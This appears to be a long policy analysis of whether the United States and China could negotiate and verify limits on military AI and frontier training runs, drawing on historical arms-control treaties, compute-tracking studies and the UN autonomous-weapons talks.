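Many people think that rivals can limit important weapons only when they are about equally strong. Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) cites the equal limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the SALT II, START and New START treaties. He allows for one exception, when the weaker country accepts an inferior position because it expects to lose the race. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, predicts no credible talks on controlling advanced AI until China has comparable capabilities,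 as the Soviet Union did in nuclear weapons.

The historical record gives this idea only partial support.

| Agreement | Strength of the parties | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Unequal | Unequal fleets |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States far ahead in warheads | Same ban for all |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very unequal | Different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons |
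| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal overall | More missile launchers for the Soviet Union, equal limits on missile defence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Roughly equal overall, with a Soviet lead in the banned missiles | Zero for both |

In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet both agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The test ban held back Soviet development to some extent, which makes it the clearest counterexample to Mahmood's claim that no agreement between unequal states on a critical technology has held back the weaker one's development. Neither country gave up much, because both could go on testing underground.

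The Washington treaty fits Mahmood's exception. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it could not afford to outbuild the United States. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew the smallest fleet it would accept. The United States also made concessions, scrapping unfinished battleships and accepting equality with Britain though it had the money to build the world's largest navy.

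The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal, since five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. Many of those members relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear power. China would have no such protection in a deal with the United States.

Equal strength therefore helps but isn't essential, and a great power may care more about equal terms. Japan came to resent its ratio and left the naval treaty. The Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States in a treaty that left both with none of the banned missiles.

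Parity also makes rivals more willing to sign a treaty but makes the treaty harder to enforce. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) compare AI to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should probably run, but two runners at the starting line should call off the race. Gan, however, finds that a closer rival leaves less time to respond to cheating. A country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

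### Bargaining from strength

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the former US official Chris McGuire argues that the United States should widen its lead before it negotiates. He thinks China treats AI talks mainly as a way to get American technology. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips.

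McGuire argues that China won't accept a limit that keeps it behind America while it still thinks it can catch up. He would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. That could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then want a treaty that put even modest limits on American AI, and it would be more likely to comply because superior American models could help detect and punish cheating.

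The plan might make China more willing to negotiate, but it could make the United States less willing. If a large lead raises the value to Washington of having no treaty from 1 to 4, Washington would no longer want a treaty worth 3. Goldstein and Salib note that if each extra step ahead is worth more than the last, a country that is already winning has more reason to race. McGuire does not explain why a government with a two-year lead would accept limits that one with an eight-month lead would reject.

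Frightening a rival into negotiating is also risky. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound danger to its security, but Katzke and Futerman warn that this kind of fear could provoke an attack. According to China Books Review, China's incentive for sabotage grows as it sees itself falling further behind. China could also put economic pressure on the United States. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted exports.

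Looser export controls might not stop China from building up its own chip industry. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese officials have told AI laboratories to use domestic chips for running models, and are considering whether to let them import Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. Allowing those imports would let China buy the chips it needs now while still working towards independence from foreign suppliers.

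Pressure is more likely to work when it comes with an acceptable way out. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. This is closer to how the INF Treaty came about, because American missiles in Europe were useful in the negotiations only if Washington was willing to scrap them.

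### The case against any AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg would give up on arms control for AI altogether. They believe China wants AI treaties because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They also expect China to cheat, because the Communist Party could ignore a treaty that courts would force American companies to obey.

McGuire thinks China will resist limits, and Dodge and Hochberg think it will welcome them. Both could be partly right if Beijing likes general rules that slow its competitors and dislikes precise limits on its own models. Washington might well also favor general rules that slow China and oppose precise limits on American models.

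One of Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to stop it. In the worked example above, detected cheating is worth only 1 because the other side is assumed to respond. Versailles shows that this assumption can fail, in which case even certain detection does not deter cheating.

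The victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on a defeated Germany that wanted to escape it, so it is weaker evidence about treaties that both sides choose. Even so, it helped keep the German army small until the 1930s.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk support Dodge and Hochberg's argument. But the Soviet Union also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched, which suggests that a government willing to cheat may still comply if inspectors can see what matters.

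Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China and other adversaries chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They cite evidence that the present controls leak, including fraud charges in Singapore against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through the cloud. They also cite estimates that the West's hold over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States could later face a rival that has its own advanced chips and is not bound by any agreement limiting their use.

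### Chips for safety, or talks without a trade

The United States could offer technology in return for restraint instead of threatening to withhold it. China Books Review suggests letting a few important Chinese firms use Anthropic's Mythos to test their software for flaws. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit the firms' use of the model. This would mostly help China defend itself.

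Chips would be a bigger offer. Suppose a supply of chips adds 1 to the value of keeping the deal, and a state that cheats also gets them until it is caught. With the smaller prize for cheating, compliance is worth 4 and undetected cheating 6, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50% to 40%. With a decisive lead at stake, it falls only from 89% to 85%, so the offer does little when the prize for cheating is very large. China could also use the chips to train the models that the deal was supposed to prevent, and Washington couldn't take back chips already sold.

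In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) rejects such a trade for another reason. He argues that making AI safe is hard, and a country that does it only as a concession will probably do it badly. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes precautions for its own benefit and the two exchange methods for finding dangerous abilities in models. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, each country would probably want even its adversary to use it. He regards binding agreements as a possible bonus.

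In the Brookings Institution's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also want the two countries to exchange information without bargaining. They would start with technical problems such as cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls and not press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download.

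These talks avoid the prisoner's dilemma because they cover only precautions that each side wants to take anyway. That makes them easier to start, but they do little to limit weapons that both sides want to keep. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

### How China sees arms control

Chinese officials have often said that military AI is dangerous. The government's 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit said "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, which gives it a reason to control Chinese models whatever the United States does.

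China has been much more suspicious of agreements that might preserve another country's advantage. In 1963, a year before its first nuclear test, the Chinese government called the Limited Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud". It has long argued that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts in their far larger nuclear arsenals before China joins any talks on reductions. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

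AI policy causes similar distrust. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, describes American policy as having moved from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas", possibly at China's expense. China can also point out that the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty.

China sometimes accepts arms limits while it is behind. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force. The ban would apply equally to all parties, and China finished a last series of tests before signing. By analogy, Beijing might accept an equal limit on AI once it thought its own models were good enough, even if American models were still better.

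### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly hacking its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would start such a project.

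This plan is appealing because states don't have to sign anything or let inspectors in. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They propose making it safer by clarifying how sabotage might escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A country may have to attack first rather than retaliate, because waiting until its rival has finished building the AI could be too late. It also has to judge when an ordinary commercial training run has become a bid for dominance, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a commercial product.

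Sabotage, like a treaty, needs good intelligence, and the attack also has to work. If a decisive lead is worth 20, the chance of stopping a cheat has to be at least 89%. A 95% chance of detecting the project and a 90% chance of disabling it give only about 86%. If getting caught led to a war worth −10 to the cheat, the required chance would fall to 17/30, or about 57%. But the rival might not believe a threat of war, because the country making it would have to fight too.

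Katzke and Futerman see this danger as a reason for a treaty. Two governments that could destroy each other's data centres might prefer inspections to constant fear of attack. The threat of sabotage may therefore be more useful as a way to start negotiations than as a substitute for them. The threat does not limit small armed drones, because they don't depend on any single data centre.

### Which limits would benefit both sides?

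Both sides would gain from a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would be tempted to break it. MacCarthy and Schonander note that when the United States and China affirmed this principle in 2024, neither made its restraint depend on the other's. A treaty would add reassurance and could bring in other nuclear states. McGuire considers nuclear launch "a class of one" because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

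A ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would appeal most to states that don't expect to need them soon. Two rivals at peace might both be glad to keep these cheap weapons away from terrorists and assassins. Ukraine has much less reason to sign during its war with Russia, and Russia is unlikely to give up a weapon that Ukraine might keep.

A ban on drone swarms currently offers the United States and China no clear mutual gain. China would lose some of the benefit of its huge drone industry. American commanders have talked about filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to stop an invasion, so a ban could weaken the defence of Taiwan. Both countries might want a ban if swarms turned out to be much better for surprise attacks than for defence, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they are.

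A training limit could bring the largest gain but would also create the strongest temptation to cheat. The RAND model suggests that each government would slow down as long as the other did, if both feared losing control of a frontier model more than they feared each other. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. But Beijing would resent a limit at today's level because it would preserve the American lead, and Washington would resent a higher one because it might let China catch up. A government that expected a decisive lead from one secret training run would keep the agreement only if it thought inspectors were very likely to find the run before it finished.

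## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Whether inspectors could find a forbidden weapon or training run depends partly on their instruments and partly on what governments will let them see. Governments refused inspections long before AI, usually because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

### Why governments keep inspectors out

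The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't be the whole reason states so seldom limit their weapons. A state under suspicion could admit enough inspectors to reveal any cheating at once, and other states wouldn't need to trust it. States rarely agree to this because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

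Monitoring therefore has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would gain more from using the information, in an attack or a build-up of its own, than from keeping the deal. On a scale of monitoring from 0 to 100, if one side needs at least 60 to feel sure the other is complying, and the other becomes dangerously exposed above 75, any level from 60 to 75 works. If the other side is dangerously exposed above 40, no level works, even if both sides want to stop racing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states whose inspectors learned only whether the other was complying could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was.

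Iraq shows what happens when no level of inspection can verify disarmament without threatening the inspected government's security. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see that office because it hid weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

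Public complaints about spies are weak evidence for this theory, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always make them. Britain's refusal of inspections between the world wars is better evidence because the Admiralty explained it in secret. In 1932 it told the cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces but accepted limits on battleships, which foreign spies could count from outside the shipyard.

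### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted seven. In a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they reminded him that they had come down from about twenty.

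A misunderstanding caused some of the trouble. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

The rest was the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Khrushchev said that more than three visits would amount to spying. After long talks with him in July 1962, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles". Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared even more about hiding Soviet weakness, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

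It is hard to say how much the four extra visits would have helped. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 53% chance. Real inspectors would have chosen better, but nobody knew how much better. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both three and seven political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

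On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to another U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal and so needed no inspectors.

### Two tests for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked why inspection is much harder to arrange for some technologies than for others. They proposed two tests. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

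| | Few other uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: states watch from outside or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: close inspection is necessary but tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

Limits on a technology can become easier to verify as the technology changes. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the two governments could agree on limits and check them by satellite.

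Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category, which they call a "dead zone", because its military uses will look like its civilian ones and because armies and companies will use it for nearly everything. They suggest rules on what states do with AI instead of limits on what AI they own. Under such rules, though, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

That forecast is persuasive for AI software but fits the chips less well. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and the fermenters that can make either beer or biological weapons. A cluster is a big, hot building full of equipment that few companies can make, which helps inspectors. But the same building may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day, and its owners will not want foreign inspectors to see either job.

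### Checking autonomous weapons

Inspectors can count the drones in a warehouse, weigh their warheads and look at their cameras. They can examine a random sample rather than every drone. If 1% of a stock of 100,000 drones contained a forbidden part, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one drone with that part.

Sampling doesn't help with software that soldiers can install after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for what an AI system will do.

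One proposal is to keep records of human authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a control system whose log would record each automated verdict with the name of the officer who approved the plan. Some checks would run only after the machine regained its radio link. A drone that explodes on its target can't reconnect afterwards, so it would have to send its record before the attack, when jamming is often worst.

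The scope of the approval matters even more. An officer might approve an attack on one particular tank, or on anything that moves in a valley for the next eight hours. Either approval would be logged under the officer's name, but most people would call the weapon in the second case autonomous. A treaty would have to limit the area, duration and types of target that a single approval could cover.

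An army at war also can't show its enemy a current list of who attacked what, but it could hand over a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and an altered file produces a different string. The hash by itself reveals practically nothing, but inspectors could check the full record against it after the war. The army couldn't rewrite its records later without being detected, though it could still write false ones in the first place or fly other drones that keep no records.

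Such records would be more useful inside a country than between enemies. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, investigators could have used a reliable log to see what the software had recommended and who had accepted it.

Inspectors could also read military manuals, watch tests and attend exercises. This would reveal some of an army's habits, which matter because an army that never practises with autonomous weapons will probably use them badly. But armies can rewrite manuals quickly and do much of their testing in simulators. Inspectors who see a soldier approve every shot during an exercise learn how the weapon worked that day, but not whether it can fire without his approval. Generals would also object to letting a rival's inspectors watch their tactics at close range.

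Special hardware might help with verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility of fitting military drones with secure chip modules that could give assurances about how the drones make decisions. So far this is only an idea. A module that only reports could stop reporting at any moment, so the arrangement would last only while both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other stopped. It would also add cost to a weapon that Ukraine builds by the million, often from ordinary commercial parts.

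A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would be especially hard to verify. Governments would be very reluctant to show a rival the software inside their nuclear command systems, because anyone who understood it well enough to verify the rule might also learn how to disable the system.

All this makes a treaty on autonomy very hard to verify. A limit on all small armed drones, or on the vehicles that launch them, would at least cover things inspectors can see.

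### Counting chips and finding data centres

A limit on training AI models gives inspectors something physical to look for, the chips used in training. *How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the inspectors' job into three parts: following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work.

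New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count nearly all the chips produced. But once a chip leaves the plant, it is easier to smuggle than uranium because it gives off no radiation for border guards to detect, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

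Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

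Satellites can help detect large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers that look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

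In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Scher and colleagues think these agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are.

Electricity records get less useful as sites shrink. Researchers have estimated that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred chips do. A government could also hide a site by generating its own power or by putting the site inside a factory that already needs a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government deliberately conceals its sites, inspectors can't rule out a hidden one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

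### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a long training run it might manage 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip would therefore take 10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^12, seconds to reach the limit. A government would need roughly 320,000 chips to get there in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), or about 80,000 to get there in a year.

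A cheat who takes four times as long over the run needs to hide only a quarter as many chips, but inspectors also have four times as long to find them. Even the slower run would draw about 80 MW, which would be hard to miss in satellite images unless someone had gone to great lengths to disguise the site. However, a million missing chips would be enough for three of the 90-day runs at once.

Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the amount of computation used in training. Two set the cap at 10^27 floating-point operations, one at 10^25, and one, by Scher and colleagues, at 10^24.

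| Ceiling (operations) | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run | Power for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 80 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 | 0.08 MW |

People who are most worried about AI want the lowest limit on training compute, which is by far the hardest to enforce. If the limit were 10^24 floating-point operations, a government could break the treaty by running one shipping container of chips for a year. That is why Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and why their plan depends so heavily on tracking chips from the factory.

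As algorithms improve, the training runs that even a high ceiling was meant to prevent need less compute and move towards the bottom of the table. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, a model that now takes 10^27 operations will take about 6 × 10^25 in three years. A cheat could train it in 90 days on 20,000 chips or in a year on 5,000, and the smaller site would draw 5 MW, which is below the size that satellites find reliably. Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites.

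States could try to restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that this would be harder to monitor than past weapons programmes, since the work needs relatively few chips and leaves few other physical traces. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers and on published papers, which reveal only the work that researchers aren't hiding.

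Distributed training creates a different gap. Chips in a large run normally exchange data constantly, so companies put them in one place. Newer methods need less communication and could let a violator divide 80,000 chips among ten sites of 8,000. Each site would draw about 8 MW and look unremarkable from above, so inspectors would have to recognize that all ten were working on the same training run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites the researchers Seferis and Fist, who argue that inspectors can catch training spread over several providers if they can work out what kind of job each provider's machines are running.

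Post-training is the most difficult of the three for a treaty that counts operations. A company can legally train a model to just below the ceiling and then improve it with many smaller runs. Scher and colleagues would limit post-training to 10^23 operations, but 32 chips could do that much in 90 days. A model can also give better answers without new training if its user lets it work longer on each problem. Daley therefore considers training compute a useful warning sign for the near future but doubts that it will remain one.

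### Checking what the chips are doing

Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips in declared buildings, where inspectors could watch how their owners use them. Owners would declare each job, and inspectors would have to confirm that the chips are doing that job and nothing else, preferably without seeing the model or its data.

Power use is one possible clue, because training a model draws power in a different pattern from ordinary use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power of one Nvidia H200 chip and could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't among the detector's examples. They also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. They tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training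 in three of the four cases.

A detector of this sort learns from examples of cheating, so a government might evade it with a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). He clamped a sensor around the power supply of one H200 GPU, recorded what permitted work looked like, and set software to flag anything else. Without having been given any examples of training, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained it, including training under five kinds of disguise. In one day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

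The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave a legitimate job out of it, the alarm goes off constantly and they soon notice the omission. But if the owner tampers with the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training.

Kimpson's equipment has been built and works, which makes it more convincing than most writing about verification, but it is still far from ready to verify a treaty. The model in his tests had 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while frontier models have many hundreds of billions or more. He did not test an opponent who kept adjusting the disguise until the alarm stopped. The equipment gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 80,000 chips would produce about 9,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and inspectors could probably cut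 the number a lot by comparing chips, since a large training run makes thousands of them work in step.

Other designers would check the data instead of the current. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a small device to every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre, to compute hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. The owner couldn't substitute other data, because its hashes wouldn't match.

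The auditor then needs to know whether the declared job produced that data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes running parts of the job again on two sets of computers, one that the owner trusts and one that the inspector trusts, and comparing the results, so that neither side has to trust the other's machines. AI chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, so the comparison has to allow for small differences without letting a cheat hide anything in them.

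The most ambitious proposals would have the chip itself record its work and sign the record with a secret key. Cryptography could in principle prove a statement such as "this run used fewer than 10^27 operations" while revealing nothing else about the run. But the country under inspection would own the chip and could take it apart in a well-equipped laboratory to look for the key. Millions of older chips lack the necessary security and would need external sensors.

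If every other method fails, inspectors can ask the owner to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because every chip would sit in a monitored building, where the operator could cut power to all of them from a single point. A shutdown would be very expensive for a company with customers.

None of these instruments would help at a site that inspectors don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that most proposals focus on chips already under monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends layering several checks so that each covers weaknesses in the others. Three independent checks that each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat would together catch one 87.5% of the time, close to the 89% needed to deter a cheat who expects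 a decisive lead. But current sensors, network devices and chip records would all fail if the run took place in an undeclared building. Only satellites, chip inventories and informants would still help there.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks improving one part of verification can make another part worse. He has in mind a fairly modest treaty under which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without promising to stop them.

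To check a limit on military AI, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. Over time, these figures would also show how quickly a country can start a large project, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. AI increases this risk because software that can spot a hidden training run in the data can also extract other secrets from it. A government also has to worry about what its rival could learn from the same data in ten years with better software.

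Daley expects a cycle to follow. A government that fears spying hands over less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in the test-ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret. Seismologists could narrow the range of plausible answers, but they couldn't tell the US Senate how much risk to accept.

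People who design verification systems reply that they can prove compliance without exposing what states and firms want to hide. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible in this way. Cankaya's proposed hashes and paired computers are attempts to do this. Kimpson's sensor could work similarly if a sealed device that both sides had examined turned the measurements of the current into a yes or no and then deleted them. As it stands, his method gives the inspector the full recording, which would probably show a good deal about when a laboratory runs its experiments.

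Daley reasonably wants designers to show exactly what else an inspector could learn, including by asking many questions or combining the answers with satellite pictures. He calls it a conjecture that a system could pass such a test against a powerful state. Existing methods have reduced leaks only in small trials. Even a perfect system couldn't stop an intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from sources outside the treaty.

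But the cycle he describes depends on each side asking for more access whenever it feels uncertain, and governments that want a deal sometimes ask for less. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It dropped the demand after considering what Soviet officers might see in American factories, and the two sides settled for narrower checks. Better sensors also made agreement easier in the 1970s, when satellites let each side count missiles without on-site inspections. This worked because missile silos are easy to recognise, so the precedent is much better for limits on large data centres than for limits that depend on knowing what the software does.

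Governments may resist intrusive checks even if the technology improves. AMC Insights expects them to accept reporting rules and inspections triggered by specific events long before they give anyone deep access to systems or training data. Reports have some value because a false one gives inspectors something to disprove. Reports would probably be enough for Daley's treaty if both governments mainly wanted to avoid surprises, but too weak for a ban that one of them badly wanted to escape.

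Under either kind of treaty, inspectors need to discover a training run before it ends. If they discover a 90-day run on day 100, the model already exists and its owners could have copied it to a dozen places. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a quick way to challenge a suspicious site, and penalties agreed in advance.

He also suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing equipment together before their governments negotiate, so that they can at least agree on what it detects and what sensitive information it reveals. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and trying out the monitoring methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. At the rate of improvement in the example above, the compute needed to train a given model would halve about 27 times in that time.

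## What have governments managed to agree so far?

Governments have not agreed on any treaty that limits military AI. At the United Nations, 128 countries have promised to keep working on a text about autonomous weapons until 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States and China have said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and have agreed to talk about advanced AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. None of these steps requires inspectors, which is one reason governments could take them.

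### The UN talks before 2026

The UN discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. A protocol binds only the countries that join it.

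CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked for an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. The members then set up a formal group of government experts, which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. One, which required no concessions, was that international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons.

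The experts found it much harder to define an autonomous weapon. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition, covering only weapons that nobody could switch off and that worked without any human involvement from start to finish. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support banning its use while giving up very little. A broad definition would also cover missile defences that many navies have relied on for decades.

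The experts also disagreed about human control. Many governments and campaigners wanted the text to require "meaningful human control" over every attack. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. A commander can exercise judgment once, when launching a weapon that will search for targets for several hours, while control suggests that someone can still intervene after the launch.

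In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, binding or not, so both supporters and opponents of a binding treaty could accept the wording. The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Progress was slow, and the Dutch chair was still revising the draft in January 2026, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

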